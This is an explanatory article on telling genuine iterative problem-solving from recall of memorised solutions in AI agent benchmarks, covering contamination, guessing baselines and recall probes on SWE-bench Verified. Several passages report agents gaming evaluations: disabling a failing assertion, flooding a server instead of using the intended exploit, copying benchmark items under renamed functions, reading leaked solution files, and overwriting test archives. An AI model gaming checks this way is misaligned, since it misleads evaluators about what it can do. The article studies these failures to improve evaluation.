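# Telling iterative problem-solving from memorised solutions in AI agent evaluations

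## What an agent evaluation sees, and what it can mistake for problem-solving

An AI agent is a language model that can act in an environment, for example by running commands and editing files, and see the results. Companies, government institutes and academic groups evaluate agents by setting them tasks and scoring what they submit. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks. Many benchmarks reuse problems that people have already solved, such as old bugs in open-source software and challenges from past hacking contests and closed data-science competitions. The solutions are often on the public web, and developers train language models on text from the web.

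When an agent writes a program, tests it, revises it and ends with a good score, there are at least two possible explanations. The agent may have used its test results to work out the solution, or it may have reproduced a solution from its training data and edited it until it ran. Both can produce the same final program and the same score.

### How a run proceeds

A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness gives it the task, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and determines when the run ends. An evaluation of an agent therefore tests the harness and the model together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

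Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write a run as a sequence:

$$\mathcal{H}_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

Here $q$ is the task, $\tau_t$ is the model's reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action and $o_t$ is the observation the environment returns. The last step has no observation because $a_T$ is the final answer. The reasoning at each step can draw on everything before it, so an error message at step 3 can change the code at step 4. The full record of a run is called its trajectory.

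Iteration here means changing a solution because of information from an earlier attempt at the same task. An agent can make forty attempts without iterating if nothing it sees affects what it does next. The opposite of iteration is a one-shot attempt, in which the agent produces a complete solution without any result from the environment.

A grader then scores the run, usually by checking only the end state. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic recommends grading the result rather than the path in most cases, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. This is sensible advice, but grading only the result does not show how the agent reached it. Luo and Peng (2026) point out in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that ordinary scoring gives the same point to an agent that solved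 a question from the information it was meant to use and to one that came across the answer along the way.

### Five submissions and four explanations

In an invented task modelled on those of Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, an agent gets 20,000 recordings of bat calls, each labelled with one of six species, and 5,000 unlabelled ones. It must write a program that names the species in the unlabelled recordings. It may submit five times, and after each submission it learns what percentage it got right. Its submissions score 62, 70, 69, 74 and 81 per cent. The benchmark records the best score, 81.

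Most people would first say that the agent used the feedback. After scoring 62, it checked which labelled recordings its program got wrong, found that two species call at nearly the same pitch, and added the length of each call as an input. A larger classifier then did slightly worse, so the agent dropped it and cleaned up the background noise instead. On this account, the agent would have stayed at about 62 if the harness had withheld every result.

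Now suppose the competition closed in 2021, the winner published the code, and that code was in the model's training data. The agent's first submission is the winning program, written from memory with a few faults, such as reading the audio at the wrong sampling rate or calling a library function that no longer exists. It might well still score 62. Each result lets the agent fix one fault, so the trajectory looks much like the earlier one, with a run, an error, an edit and a better score. Strictly speaking, this is iteration too, since the agent changes the program because of what it saw. But the loop contributed only the repairs, while the main idea behind the final score of 81 per cent came from the training data.

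An agent that makes five submissions has five chances to succeed by luck. Even if it ignored every score and wrote five unrelated programs, its best result so far could never go down. Model outputs vary from run to run, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts, even if the agent learns nothing from them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured something close to this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and counted a question as solved if any submission was right. When the models were told only that their answer had been saved, the score still rose by 9.3 percentage points between the first submission and the highest level reached. It rose by 25.2 points when they were told whether each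 answer was correct. The models had no tools in this test, so none of the 9.3-point gain came from outside information about the answers. Some of it may have come from models reconsidering their answers rather than from luck, but the comparison does not separate the two.

The remaining explanation is a flaw in the grading. Perhaps the organisers split the bat recordings at random, so calls from the same microphone on the same night are in both the labelled and unlabelled files. A classifier can then learn each site's background hum instead of each species' call, and it will fail at a new site. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes this shared-source leak from two others: test samples that nearly duplicate training samples, and repeated queries against the same hidden test set. Each percentage the agent gets back reveals a little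 about the 5,000 hidden labels. Kaggle can keep a second, private leaderboard for this reason. *MLE-bench* (2024), which turns past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents, scores against the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfit the public one.

Agents also exploit graders in ways that are not overfitting in the statistical sense. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports on a search through old evaluation logs at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (a line that stops a program when some condition does not hold). It disabled the assertion, and the tests passed. In another, GPT-4o had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but instead flooded the server with random data until it went down. The GPT-4o task came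 from an internal version of CVE-Bench, where grader exploits accounted for successful solutions in at least 4.8 per cent of the logs. The figure was only 0.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects.

An agent can pass a task without solving it or looking for a flaw in the grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and the grader counts doing nothing as the right outcome.

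These explanations can all be true at once. In a single run, the agent could remember the winner's general design, tune it on feedback, and benefit from the leaky split. The practical question is how much each contributed to the starting score of 62 and to the rise from 62 to 81.

### Degrees of recall

Recall means producing a solution, or its decisive part, from training data instead of working it out from the task, and it can happen to varying degrees.

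Verbatim recall is at one end of the range. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying memorisation, uses a standard test for it, which is to split a training document in two, give the model the first part, and check whether it produces the second part exactly. In the bat task, the agent would write out the winner's program line by line, including the comments. This is the easiest kind of recall to prove, but its absence is only weak evidence against other kinds, because models very often learn facts and styles without being able to reproduce any document that contained them.

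A near-duplicate solution matches an existing one in everything that matters but differs in names, order or wording. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents have to improve other language models by further training, gives an example. Claude Opus 4.6 put benchmark items into the training data for the model it was improving, adding the suffix "_custom" to the function names but leaving the logic, documentation and test cases unchanged. It was copying from the benchmark rather than from memory, but a remembered program with renamed variables would look the same.

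An agent that applies a known recipe is further along the range. Suppose nobody has published a solution for these bats, but the agent has seen hundreds of write-ups on sound classification. Many of them turn each recording into an image of its frequencies, adapt an existing image classifier, and average several versions. The agent does the same and scores well. It did not copy a program, and the data are new to it, but it knew the decisive steps before the run began. General skill, at the far end, would be the ability to study the recordings, work out what distinguishes the species, and build something suitable even where no recipe fits.

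Researchers disagree about where following a recipe ends and skill begins, understandably, since a human engineer who uses the same recipe gets credit for competence. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define contamination quite broadly. They call a training item a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, whatever the wording. For example, a test question from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The reference answer uses a stack, but a document in the training data of the open model Olmo 3 counts as a duplicate because it does the same task by recursion. By this standard, Olmo 3's training data held a duplicate of every MBPP problem and of 76 per cent of the problems they checked from the contest site CodeForces.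 It is unclear whether a model that learned list-flattening this way is remembering an answer or knows how to flatten lists.

One way to test this is to check whether a gain carries over to other problems. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which was not used in training. It did not change on TrueDetective, a different benchmark of mystery stories. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model learned more than specific answers but did not learn how to reason about mysteries in general. The evidence for this limit is mixed. Olmo 3 scores near chance on TrueDetective, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence, and training on duplicates of MBPP problems did raise the score on a separate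 programming benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent.

The same paper also records an objection of principle. Developers may aim to cover every common task in training, in which case a model that generalises only shallowly could still do most of what people want from it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research in which memorising looks more like a precondition for generalising than the opposite of learning. Probably no single dividing line between memorising and learning will suit every purpose. Memorised solutions are nearly as good as skill if next year's tasks resemble last year's, so the distinction starts to matter when the tasks change.

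### How a solution reaches the agent

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data, or when the model can access them during the test. This can happen in three ways.

Training data is the route that leaves the least evidence, because the exposure happens before the run and may not show in the trajectory. Developers filter benchmark items out of their training text, mostly by looking for matching strings. But when Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published filtering methods to the semantic duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of them.

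An agent with web access can also find the solution during the test. *Search time Contamination*, from Scale AI, named this problem. Wang and colleagues grade its severity by whether the search turns up only pages about the benchmark, the text or source of the question, or the question together with its answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, their agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. In one run on another medical benchmark, it found the answer on a homework site, abandoned its own reasoning and submitted that answer. The overall effect on scores was modest, up to 4 per cent on the worst-affected benchmark.

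An agent that used a leaked answer may not have needed it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 11 problems from the web-research benchmark BrowseComp that the agent had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks removed, it still got 8 of the 11 right.

The third route is the test environment itself. CAISI found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file left accessible to them. Zhu and colleagues report that in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics processor code, the correct results stayed in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials, which also means that those trials were not independent of each other. Using tasks newer than the model keeps their solutions out of its training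 data, but agents may still find them through search or in leftover files.

### What rides on the difference

People read an agent's benchmark score, even on a competition that closed in 2021, as a prediction of how it will do on new work, such as recordings that nobody has classified. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI log search calls this external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. An agent that reached 81 per cent by using feedback has a fair chance of coping with a new set of bats. If it remembered the winning program instead, the score does not help predict whether it will cope.

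Leaked answers can also distort comparisons between models. Luo and Peng planted a short source in the search results for 135 trivia-style questions, sometimes with the correct answer and sometimes with a wrong one. Accuracy was 19 to 26 points higher with the correct version. Without a planted source, the larger of two Qwen models led the smaller by 5 points. The lead disappeared when the correct answer was planted, so a benchmark with leaked answers could have hidden a real difference in ability.

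The stakes are higher in safety assessments, which governments and developers use to judge whether a model could, for instance, break into computer systems. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on agents that probe systems for security holes, warns that published write-ups in the training data can make an agent look better at discovering vulnerabilities than it is. Models also often take shortcuts during the test. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model studied tried to cheat on some of the institute's hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues argue that an evaluation with one submission and a small budget may instead understate what a model can do, since some models solve hard tasks only after long work.

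An agent that remembers a published attack can use it against any system whose owner has not installed the fix, so recall can cause harm and an assessor should count it as a capability. Finding a vulnerability that nobody has described is a different capability, and passing a published challenge is weak evidence of it unless the assessor can show that the agent did not already have the answer.

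## What theory says: when a task requires iteration

An agent can finish some tasks without looking at any results, so a good score on those tasks is not evidence that it can use feedback. To test that ability, an evaluator has to know which tasks require feedback, and that depends on the model as well as the task.

### A definition of agentic tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, needed a definition because they wanted to compare single agents with teams of agents, and earlier comparisons had mostly used tasks that a model can answer in one go. They call a task agentic when the best strategy that interacts with the environment does substantially better than the best answer given without it:

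$$\frac{V_{\text{int}} - V_{\text{one}}}{V_{\text{int}}} > \delta, \qquad V_{\text{int}} = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)], \quad V_{\text{one}} = \max_{g} \mathbb{E}[R(g(x))]$$

Here $V_{\text{int}}$ is the best average score with interaction and $V_{\text{one}}$ the best without it. The policy $\pi$ is a rule that chooses each action based on everything the agent has seen so far, $\tau$ now stands for the whole trajectory the policy produces, and $R$ is the score. The function $g$ answers the task $x$ in a single pass, with no environment. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over instances of the task and any randomness in the environment. The fraction is the share of the best interactive score that a one-shot answer cannot reach, and the task is agentic if that share exceeds a task-dependent threshold $\delta$. If the best interactive agent scored 81 on the bat recordings and the best one-shot program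 scored 62, the share would be 19/81, or about 0.23.

According to Kim and colleagues, an agentic benchmark must also have three properties. Later actions have to depend on earlier observations, important information has to be unavailable until the agent asks for it, and the agent has to update its beliefs as evidence comes in. They also required more than three rounds of action and observation in each of the six benchmarks they used. This last rule is a weak filter, since one run they print from the Minecraft crafting benchmark Plancraft takes only three turns: the agent looks up the recipe for a diorite wall, moves the stone into the crafting grid and crafts the wall.

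The diorite run also shows that interaction is broader than iteration. The agent needed the environment to get the recipe, but it never built a wall, saw what was wrong with it and built a better one. So a task can be agentic by this definition without requiring revision.

Taken literally, the formula allows $g$ to solve tasks by recall, because $g$ can be any function, including a table that lists every task in a benchmark next to its published solution. On a fixed benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, where programmers have already written every fix, that table scores 100 per cent in one go, so the numerator falls to zero and no task counts as agentic. The definition is only useful if $g$ ranges over what existing models can do. Kim and colleagues do say that "agentic" is relative to current models, and they expect that SWE-bench tasks may stop being agentic as models improve. However,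 a task could also stop being agentic because the next model trained on its solution, and the formula does not distinguish this from improvement.

### What the environment supplies

Sometimes the environment contains a fact that the task description leaves out. For example, if the harness picks a random four-digit code at the start of each run and writes it to a file, an agent that never opens the file has one chance in 10,000 of giving the right code, however capable it is and whatever it has read. In other tasks, the agent has all the information from the start and lacks only the ability to work through it. A sufficiently careful reader could usually work out what a program will print from its source code and inputs, but models make mistakes when they read code, so they run it.

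The second kind of need shrinks as models improve, and software repair may mostly involve that kind. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Putting It All into Context* that an agent working on SWE-bench Verified can access the whole repository from the start, so it has no inherent need to explore. They took away the agent's tools, filled the prompt with as much of the code as would fit, and asked for a fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8 per cent of the tasks. They sampled eight patches for each task and chose one using tests and a majority vote, so this was not strictly a one-shot attempt. The result still casts some doubt on Kim and colleagues' classification of the benchmark as agentic. The fixes are also public, so the model may have recalled some of them rather than found them by reading the code carefully.

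An agent can also recall a missing fact instead of discovering it, if the fact has been published and is the same in every run, but it can't recall the random code, because that changes between runs.

### Two gains from the loop

The simplest way to measure what the loop contributes is to remove it. The iteration gain is the score with the full loop, $L$, minus the score of a one-shot attempt, $O$. It mixes together two benefits, however, since an agent in a loop gets information from its earlier attempts and also gets more attempts. To separate them, an evaluator needs a restart baseline, $R$, which is the best result of several independent attempts that share no memory and have the same total budget as the continuous run. Then

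$$L - O = (R - O) + (L - R)$$

The term $R - O$ is the agent's gain from having several chances. The term $L - R$ is the gain over the restart baseline, and only this part can be credited to carrying information from one attempt to the next.

What $L - R$ measures depends on what each restarted attempt is allowed to do. If each is a one-shot attempt, $L - R$ measures the value of all the feedback in the continuous run. If each is a full agent run with its own tests and error messages, $L - R$ measures only the value of remembering earlier runs, so an agent could make excellent use of error messages and still show no gain over the restarts.

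García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the iteration gain in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*. They built their benchmark to test iteration, with five tasks that ask for control software for a simulated microcontroller. The software has to do things like keep the liquid in a tank between two levels and shut off the pump if the sensor stops sending readings. Each model tried each task three times in each condition. With a single submission and no testing helpers, GPT-5.4 passed 13 of 15 runs. When it could build and test its work before submitting, it passed 14. GPT-5.4-mini went from 10 passes to 8. By the paper's calculation, 15 runs per condition can reliably detect only differences of about 45 percentage points, so neither change is strong evidence of a real effect. But GPT-5.4's 13 passes with a single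 submission show that a task may not require iteration even when its designers meant it to.

One of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, passed 4 runs in each of those conditions. It passed 8 when it could resubmit and see whether each submission had passed. The improvement looks like learning from feedback, though some of it may have come from extra guesses, since the model could submit as often as it liked within an hour. There was no restart baseline to separate the two effects.

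Other studies measure another quantity, the rise from an agent's first submission to its best one. McFadyen and colleagues call this the "iteration gain", and it averaged 14.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. Their models had a command line and could run code before the first submission, so that submission was not a one-shot attempt. A best-so-far score also never falls, so it hides cases where a model reaches a correct answer and then moves away from it, as sometimes happened on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

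*RSIBench-Data* (2026), in which agents try to improve a model by changing its training data, illustrates how much the rise varies. On a set of competition maths problems, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 stayed below 15 per cent for eight valid attempts and then jumped to 55 per cent. Codex with GPT-5.6-terra never beat its first score. The jump to 55 per cent could have come from lessons learned over eight attempts or from one lucky idea, and comparing the first and best scores can't distinguish the two.

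### How far guessing gets

It is easy to work out how well an agent would do if it learned nothing. Suppose it solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others. It fails one attempt with probability $1-p$ and fails all $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success, usually called pass@k, is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.15$ and six independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.85^6$, or 62 per cent. A loop that reaches 62 per cent in six attempts therefore has an iteration gain of 47 points without having shown any learning.

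The comparison is often less favourable to the loop than this, because both methods must have the same token budget and a model in a loop spends tokens rereading a growing record of its earlier attempts. If six tries in a loop use as many tokens as ten fresh ones, the restart baseline is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or 80 per cent, and the loop has done worse than independent restarts. The evaluator also has to give the restarts the same access to the grader, because "at least one success" is only useful to somebody who can tell which attempt succeeded.

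The formula covers pass-or-fail tasks. When scores vary continuously, an agent's best score can rise through guessing alone. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long runs with feedback, counts a submission as effective if it sets a new best score. An agent that writes unrelated programs will also set new bests, because the $n$th of $n$ independent scores is the highest so far with probability $1/n$. Over five submissions that gives $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5$, or about 2.3 new bests on average. The bat agent, with scores of 62, 70, 69, 74 and 81, set four. Five independent scores would produce four or more new bests about 9 per cent of the time, so the climb is only mild evidence of learning.

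### Why p belongs to a single task

Using a model's average one-shot score on a benchmark as $p$ can greatly overstate the restart baseline. Suppose a model solves two of ten tasks on 75 per cent of attempts and never solves the other eight. Its average score is 15 per cent, and with that as $p$ the formula gives an expected 62 per cent of tasks solved in six guesses. But six guesses will almost certainly solve the two easy tasks and none of the others, which is 20 per cent. A loop that solves four of the ten has doubled the true baseline, but an evaluator who averaged first would conclude that it did worse than repeated guessing.

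The error always goes in this direction because each further attempt adds less than the one before. The curve of pass@k against $p$ therefore bends downwards, and averaging pass@k across tasks gives a lower value than computing it from the average $p$. For this reason, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compute $1-(1-p_i)^k$ for each task $i$ and average the results.

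In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated why the average over all tasks on several benchmarks improves as a power law in the number of attempts. This is much slower than on any one task, where the chance of having failed every time shrinks exponentially. The same effect explains the difference, because a small fraction of tasks have a tiny $p$ and stay unsolved long after the rest.

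Meir and colleagues note that a task the agent has already failed several times is more likely to be a hard one. In the ten-task example, a first guess on a randomly chosen task succeeds 15 per cent of the time. Among the tasks where the first guess failed, the second succeeds only about 4 per cent of the time, although the agent has not changed. Pure guessing therefore produces a falling success rate over successive attempts on a benchmark of mixed difficulty, and a steady rate would be a sign of learning.

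Estimating $p$ for each task takes many runs. A model with a $p$ of 0.26 would fail ten one-shot attempts in a row about 5 per cent of the time, which could make $p$ look like zero, yet six guesses at that rate would succeed at least once 84 per cent of the time. Running the restarts is therefore usually safer than predicting their result from a handful of one-shot attempts.

### What one-shot failure says about recall

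Neither gain shows where a solution came from, since an agent that only repairs a remembered program can beat both baselines. An iteration requirement is meant to help rule out recall. It admits a task to a benchmark only if models fail to solve it without iteration.

A model that has memorised a complete working solution can write it down without seeing the environment. If it can't, it probably hasn't memorised one. If it then succeeds when allowed to iterate, the iteration must have contributed something.

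This argument doesn't account for partial recall. Suppose a remembered program has ten details that all have to be right, and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. The whole program works on only 35 per cent of attempts ($0.9^{10}$), so the model usually fails in one shot even though it remembers nearly everything. It can then use error messages to quickly fix the one or two details it got wrong. The task meets the iteration requirement even though the agent succeeds mostly by recall.

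A model may also know a solution but fail to produce it because of how the evaluator asked. No study cited here measures this directly for recall, but two experiments on SWE-bench Verified show that the way a model is asked can greatly change its score. Jiang and colleagues raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score without tools from 9 to 32 per cent by changing the prompt, for instance by telling the model to restate the relevant code before fixing it. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave GPT-5-nano a long prompt that contained every file it needed to edit and asked for the whole patch at once. It solved none of 100 tasks, compared with 31 when it worked as an agent. Many of the patches named files that did not exist or had wrong line numbers, which would have made even a correctly remembered fix fail.

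GPT-5-nano's 31-point gain from iteration is hard to interpret for the same reason. Raju and colleagues attribute the agent's success mainly to short steps, since its runs typically stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens while the one-shot prompt had 64,000. If they are right, the harness helped by dividing up the work, whether or not the agent learned much from its failed attempts.

The requirement can also wrongly reject tasks that a model solves at once by reasoning. García-Carrasco and colleagues wrote their own tasks and simulators, so GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have seen the exact solutions, although controllers that switch a pump on and off at set levels appear in textbooks. Its 13 one-shot passes therefore look more like the result of competence than of memory.

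### A small likelihood example

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much an evaluator can learn from a single one-shot attempt. Suppose the evaluator initially considers full recall, partial recall and no recall equally likely. The task may be hard, meaning that a model without recall almost never solves it in one shot, or easy, meaning that it usually does. After seeing the result, the evaluator multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of that result under that explanation, then rescales the three products to add up to 100 per cent.

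| | Full recall | Partial recall | No recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard task:** chance of one-shot success | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| Probability after a success | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Probability after a failure | 3% | 44% | 53% |
| **Easy task:** chance of one-shot success | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Probability after a success | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Probability after a failure | 14% | 29% | 57% |

Success on the easy task leaves the probabilities close to one third each, because success was likely under every explanation. Success on the hard task is strong evidence of recall, but only if the evaluator knows that the task is hard for a model that doesn't remember the solution. That is difficult to know when every available model may have trained on the solution, and a task that was hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's.

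Failure on the hard task nearly rules out full recall. It does little to separate partial recall from no recall, whose probabilities after a failure are 44 and 53 per cent. The result also depends on the model being able to output what it has memorised. If half of all answers failed because of formatting, regardless of what the model had memorised, the probability of full recall after a failure would be 22 per cent instead of 3. Repeating the attempt with the same prompt would not help much if the same formatting error recurred every time.

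The same arithmetic explains why tasks that every model passes, or every model fails, are useless for comparing models. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' main condition, all but the smallest of seven models passed the simplest tank task at least twice in three tries, and only GPT-5.4 ever passed the hardest. A few tasks therefore determined most of the ranking. *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that includes games and other interactive environments, flags an environment as too easy if models generally succeed at least 90 per cent of the time or if random actions succeed at least 20 per cent of the time.

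A task that every model fails in one shot and passes with the loop can't rank the models, but it does show that the loop matters. If every model fails both with and without the loop, the task may be broken. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. They recommend writing an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible.

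### Task validity

That recommendation is part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues organise around two conditions. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success exactly when the agent has completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The broken OSWorld tasks violate the "if" because a capable agent fails them, and recall violates the "only if" because an agent can pass without being able to work out the solution.

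The do-nothing agent that passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks also violates the "only if". It needed no knowledge of ticketing rules, yet it outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35 per cent. A designer who requires iteration could easily miss a flaw like this. If they test for one-shot solutions with a capable model, they will see it try to change the ticket and fail, and may conclude that the task needs interaction. But returning nothing is also a one-shot answer, and the function $g$ in Kim and colleagues' formula includes it. The checklist therefore includes reporting trivial agents' scores alongside those of real agents.

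Some shortcuts also require interaction. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were stored in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could find the archive, replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs. A model with no access to the environment can't do this, so the tasks could meet an iteration requirement and show a large iteration gain that came entirely from cheating.

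Whether a benchmark should reject tasks that models solve in one shot depends on the ability it is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the use of feedback, it should reject any task that a model can solve without feedback, because that task fails the "only if" condition. If it is meant to measure software repair, a model that reads the code and writes the correct fix at once has that ability, and rejecting the task would remove valid evidence of it.

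## Asking for the answer without the environment

In a one-shot attempt, the model still gets the full task description and sometimes the code, so it may succeed by reasoning. A recall probe also withholds information needed to solve the task. For the bat competition, an evaluator might tell a model only the competition's name and ask how the winning program processed the recordings. If the model gives the right sampling rate and classifier, it has probably read the winner's code or a description of it.

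The model could also have guessed, since sound classifiers tend to resemble each other and a model that knows the field would get some details right without having seen this program. Recall probes are hard to interpret mainly because it is hard to tell how accurate such guesses would be.

### SWE-bench Verified

Researchers have mostly run such probes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) that the project's developers have since resolved. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

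The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code, and the harness then runs tests that the agent can't see. Some of these tests fail unless the edit fixes the bug, and the others check that it has not broken anything else. The reference solution, known as the gold patch, is the fix that the project's developers adopted.

OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models had probably trained on the tasks. GPT-4o then solved 33.2 per cent of them with the best harness OpenAI tried. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. The research group Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a small set of well-known projects. A model that remembers those projects well has an advantage.

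### Naming the faulty file

Programmers normally have to search the code to find a bug before they can fix it. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested whether models could name the right file without searching. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the project's name and the text of the issue, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. The models saw no code or list of files, and the projects had about 760 Python files on average. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a path in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 76 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest, at 60 per cent.

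Liang and colleagues repeated the test on issues the models were less likely to have memorised, to find out how much of this was guessing. The table gives the average over the ten models, calculated from the paper's charts.

| Source of the issues | Number of issues | Right file named | Right file named, leaving out issues that contain a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
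| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 217 | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50% | 37% |

The abstract gives 53 per cent as the best score on the other projects, although the paper's chart shows o3 at 55 and Claude 4 Opus at 56. Accuracy was lower on two further benchmarks, at 34 per cent on RefactorBench and 25 per cent on a set of C# tasks. Those comparisons are less useful because the instructions in RefactorBench average only 15 tokens, compared with 451 for an issue in SWE-bench Verified, and C# projects may be harder to guess about.

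### How far a good guess goes

Liang and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified contain the path of a file that needs changing. These paths can't explain the gap, because the share is similar in the other Python sets, at 21 to 26 per cent, and the gap remains when those issues are left out. The filter only searched for paths and import statements, so it would have missed subtler clues. For instance, one issue concerns a class called RidgeClassifierCV, and anybody who knows that ridge regression is a linear model could guess that the file is in a folder for linear models. But clues like this presumably occur in every set.

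A model that knows the layout of a famous project, such as the website framework Django, could also often name the right file for a bug it has never read about. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because the models averaged only 50 per cent on newer issues from the same 12 projects, no better than on projects outside the benchmark. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised particular issues and are also biased towards the 12 projects in general. The file-naming results support the first conclusion much better than the second, but even the first isn't certain, because projects move their files over time and the newer bugs may have been harder to locate.

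There is also little sign that the models have memorised more of SWE-bench Verified than of the rest of SWE-bench. The difference is about 3 points, and a sample of 200 issues could easily be off by that much.

The 17-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and the newer issues probably understates how many files the models remember, because they would have guessed some of those files anyway. Suppose a model remembers the file for a share $r$ of the issues and guesses correctly on a share $g$ of the rest. Its accuracy is then

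$$A = r + (1-r)g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

With $A = 0.67$ on SWE-bench Verified and $g = 0.50$ from the newer issues, $r$ is 0.34. Leaving out the issues that contain a path gives 0.32. If the newer issues were as easy to guess as the benchmark's and the models remembered none of them, the average model remembered the file for about a third of the benchmark. This estimate is rough, but it summarises the evidence better than the best model's 76 per cent, which includes its lucky and educated guesses.

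### The same probe on BeetleBox and SWE-rebench

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar probe on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared SWE-bench Verified with two other sources. One was BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from which they took 500 issues in five popular Python projects, including Ansible and LangChain. The other was SWE-rebench, which adds new tasks over time. From it they took 109 issues from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. Each model saw either the issue alone or the issue with a list of the project's files. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

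| | Every file, issue only | Every file, with file list | At least one file, issue only | At least one file, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 76% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 21% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 43% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 28% | 34% | 74% |

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar. Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that the task should be logically impossible with so little context, and that success therefore points to training on the benchmark. Their own controls show that this claim is too strong. They say the models' training data ended in November 2024 at the latest, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file for 35 per cent of the issues from January 2025. It can't have remembered the fixes for those issues, so it must have guessed from the text and what it knew of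 the projects.

They emphasise the score that requires every file, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. Much of that ratio probably comes from the size of the fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 65 per cent for finding every file and 73 per cent for finding at least one. These scores are close, which suggests that most fixes there change a single file. On BeetleBox it scored 12 and 43 per cent, so many fixes there must involve several files, and finding them all is harder with or without memorisation. If one correct file is enough, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified is 1.7 times its BeetleBox score and about twice its SWE-rebench score. That gap is still large, and it may be an underestimate, since a fix that changes several files offers more chances to get one right.

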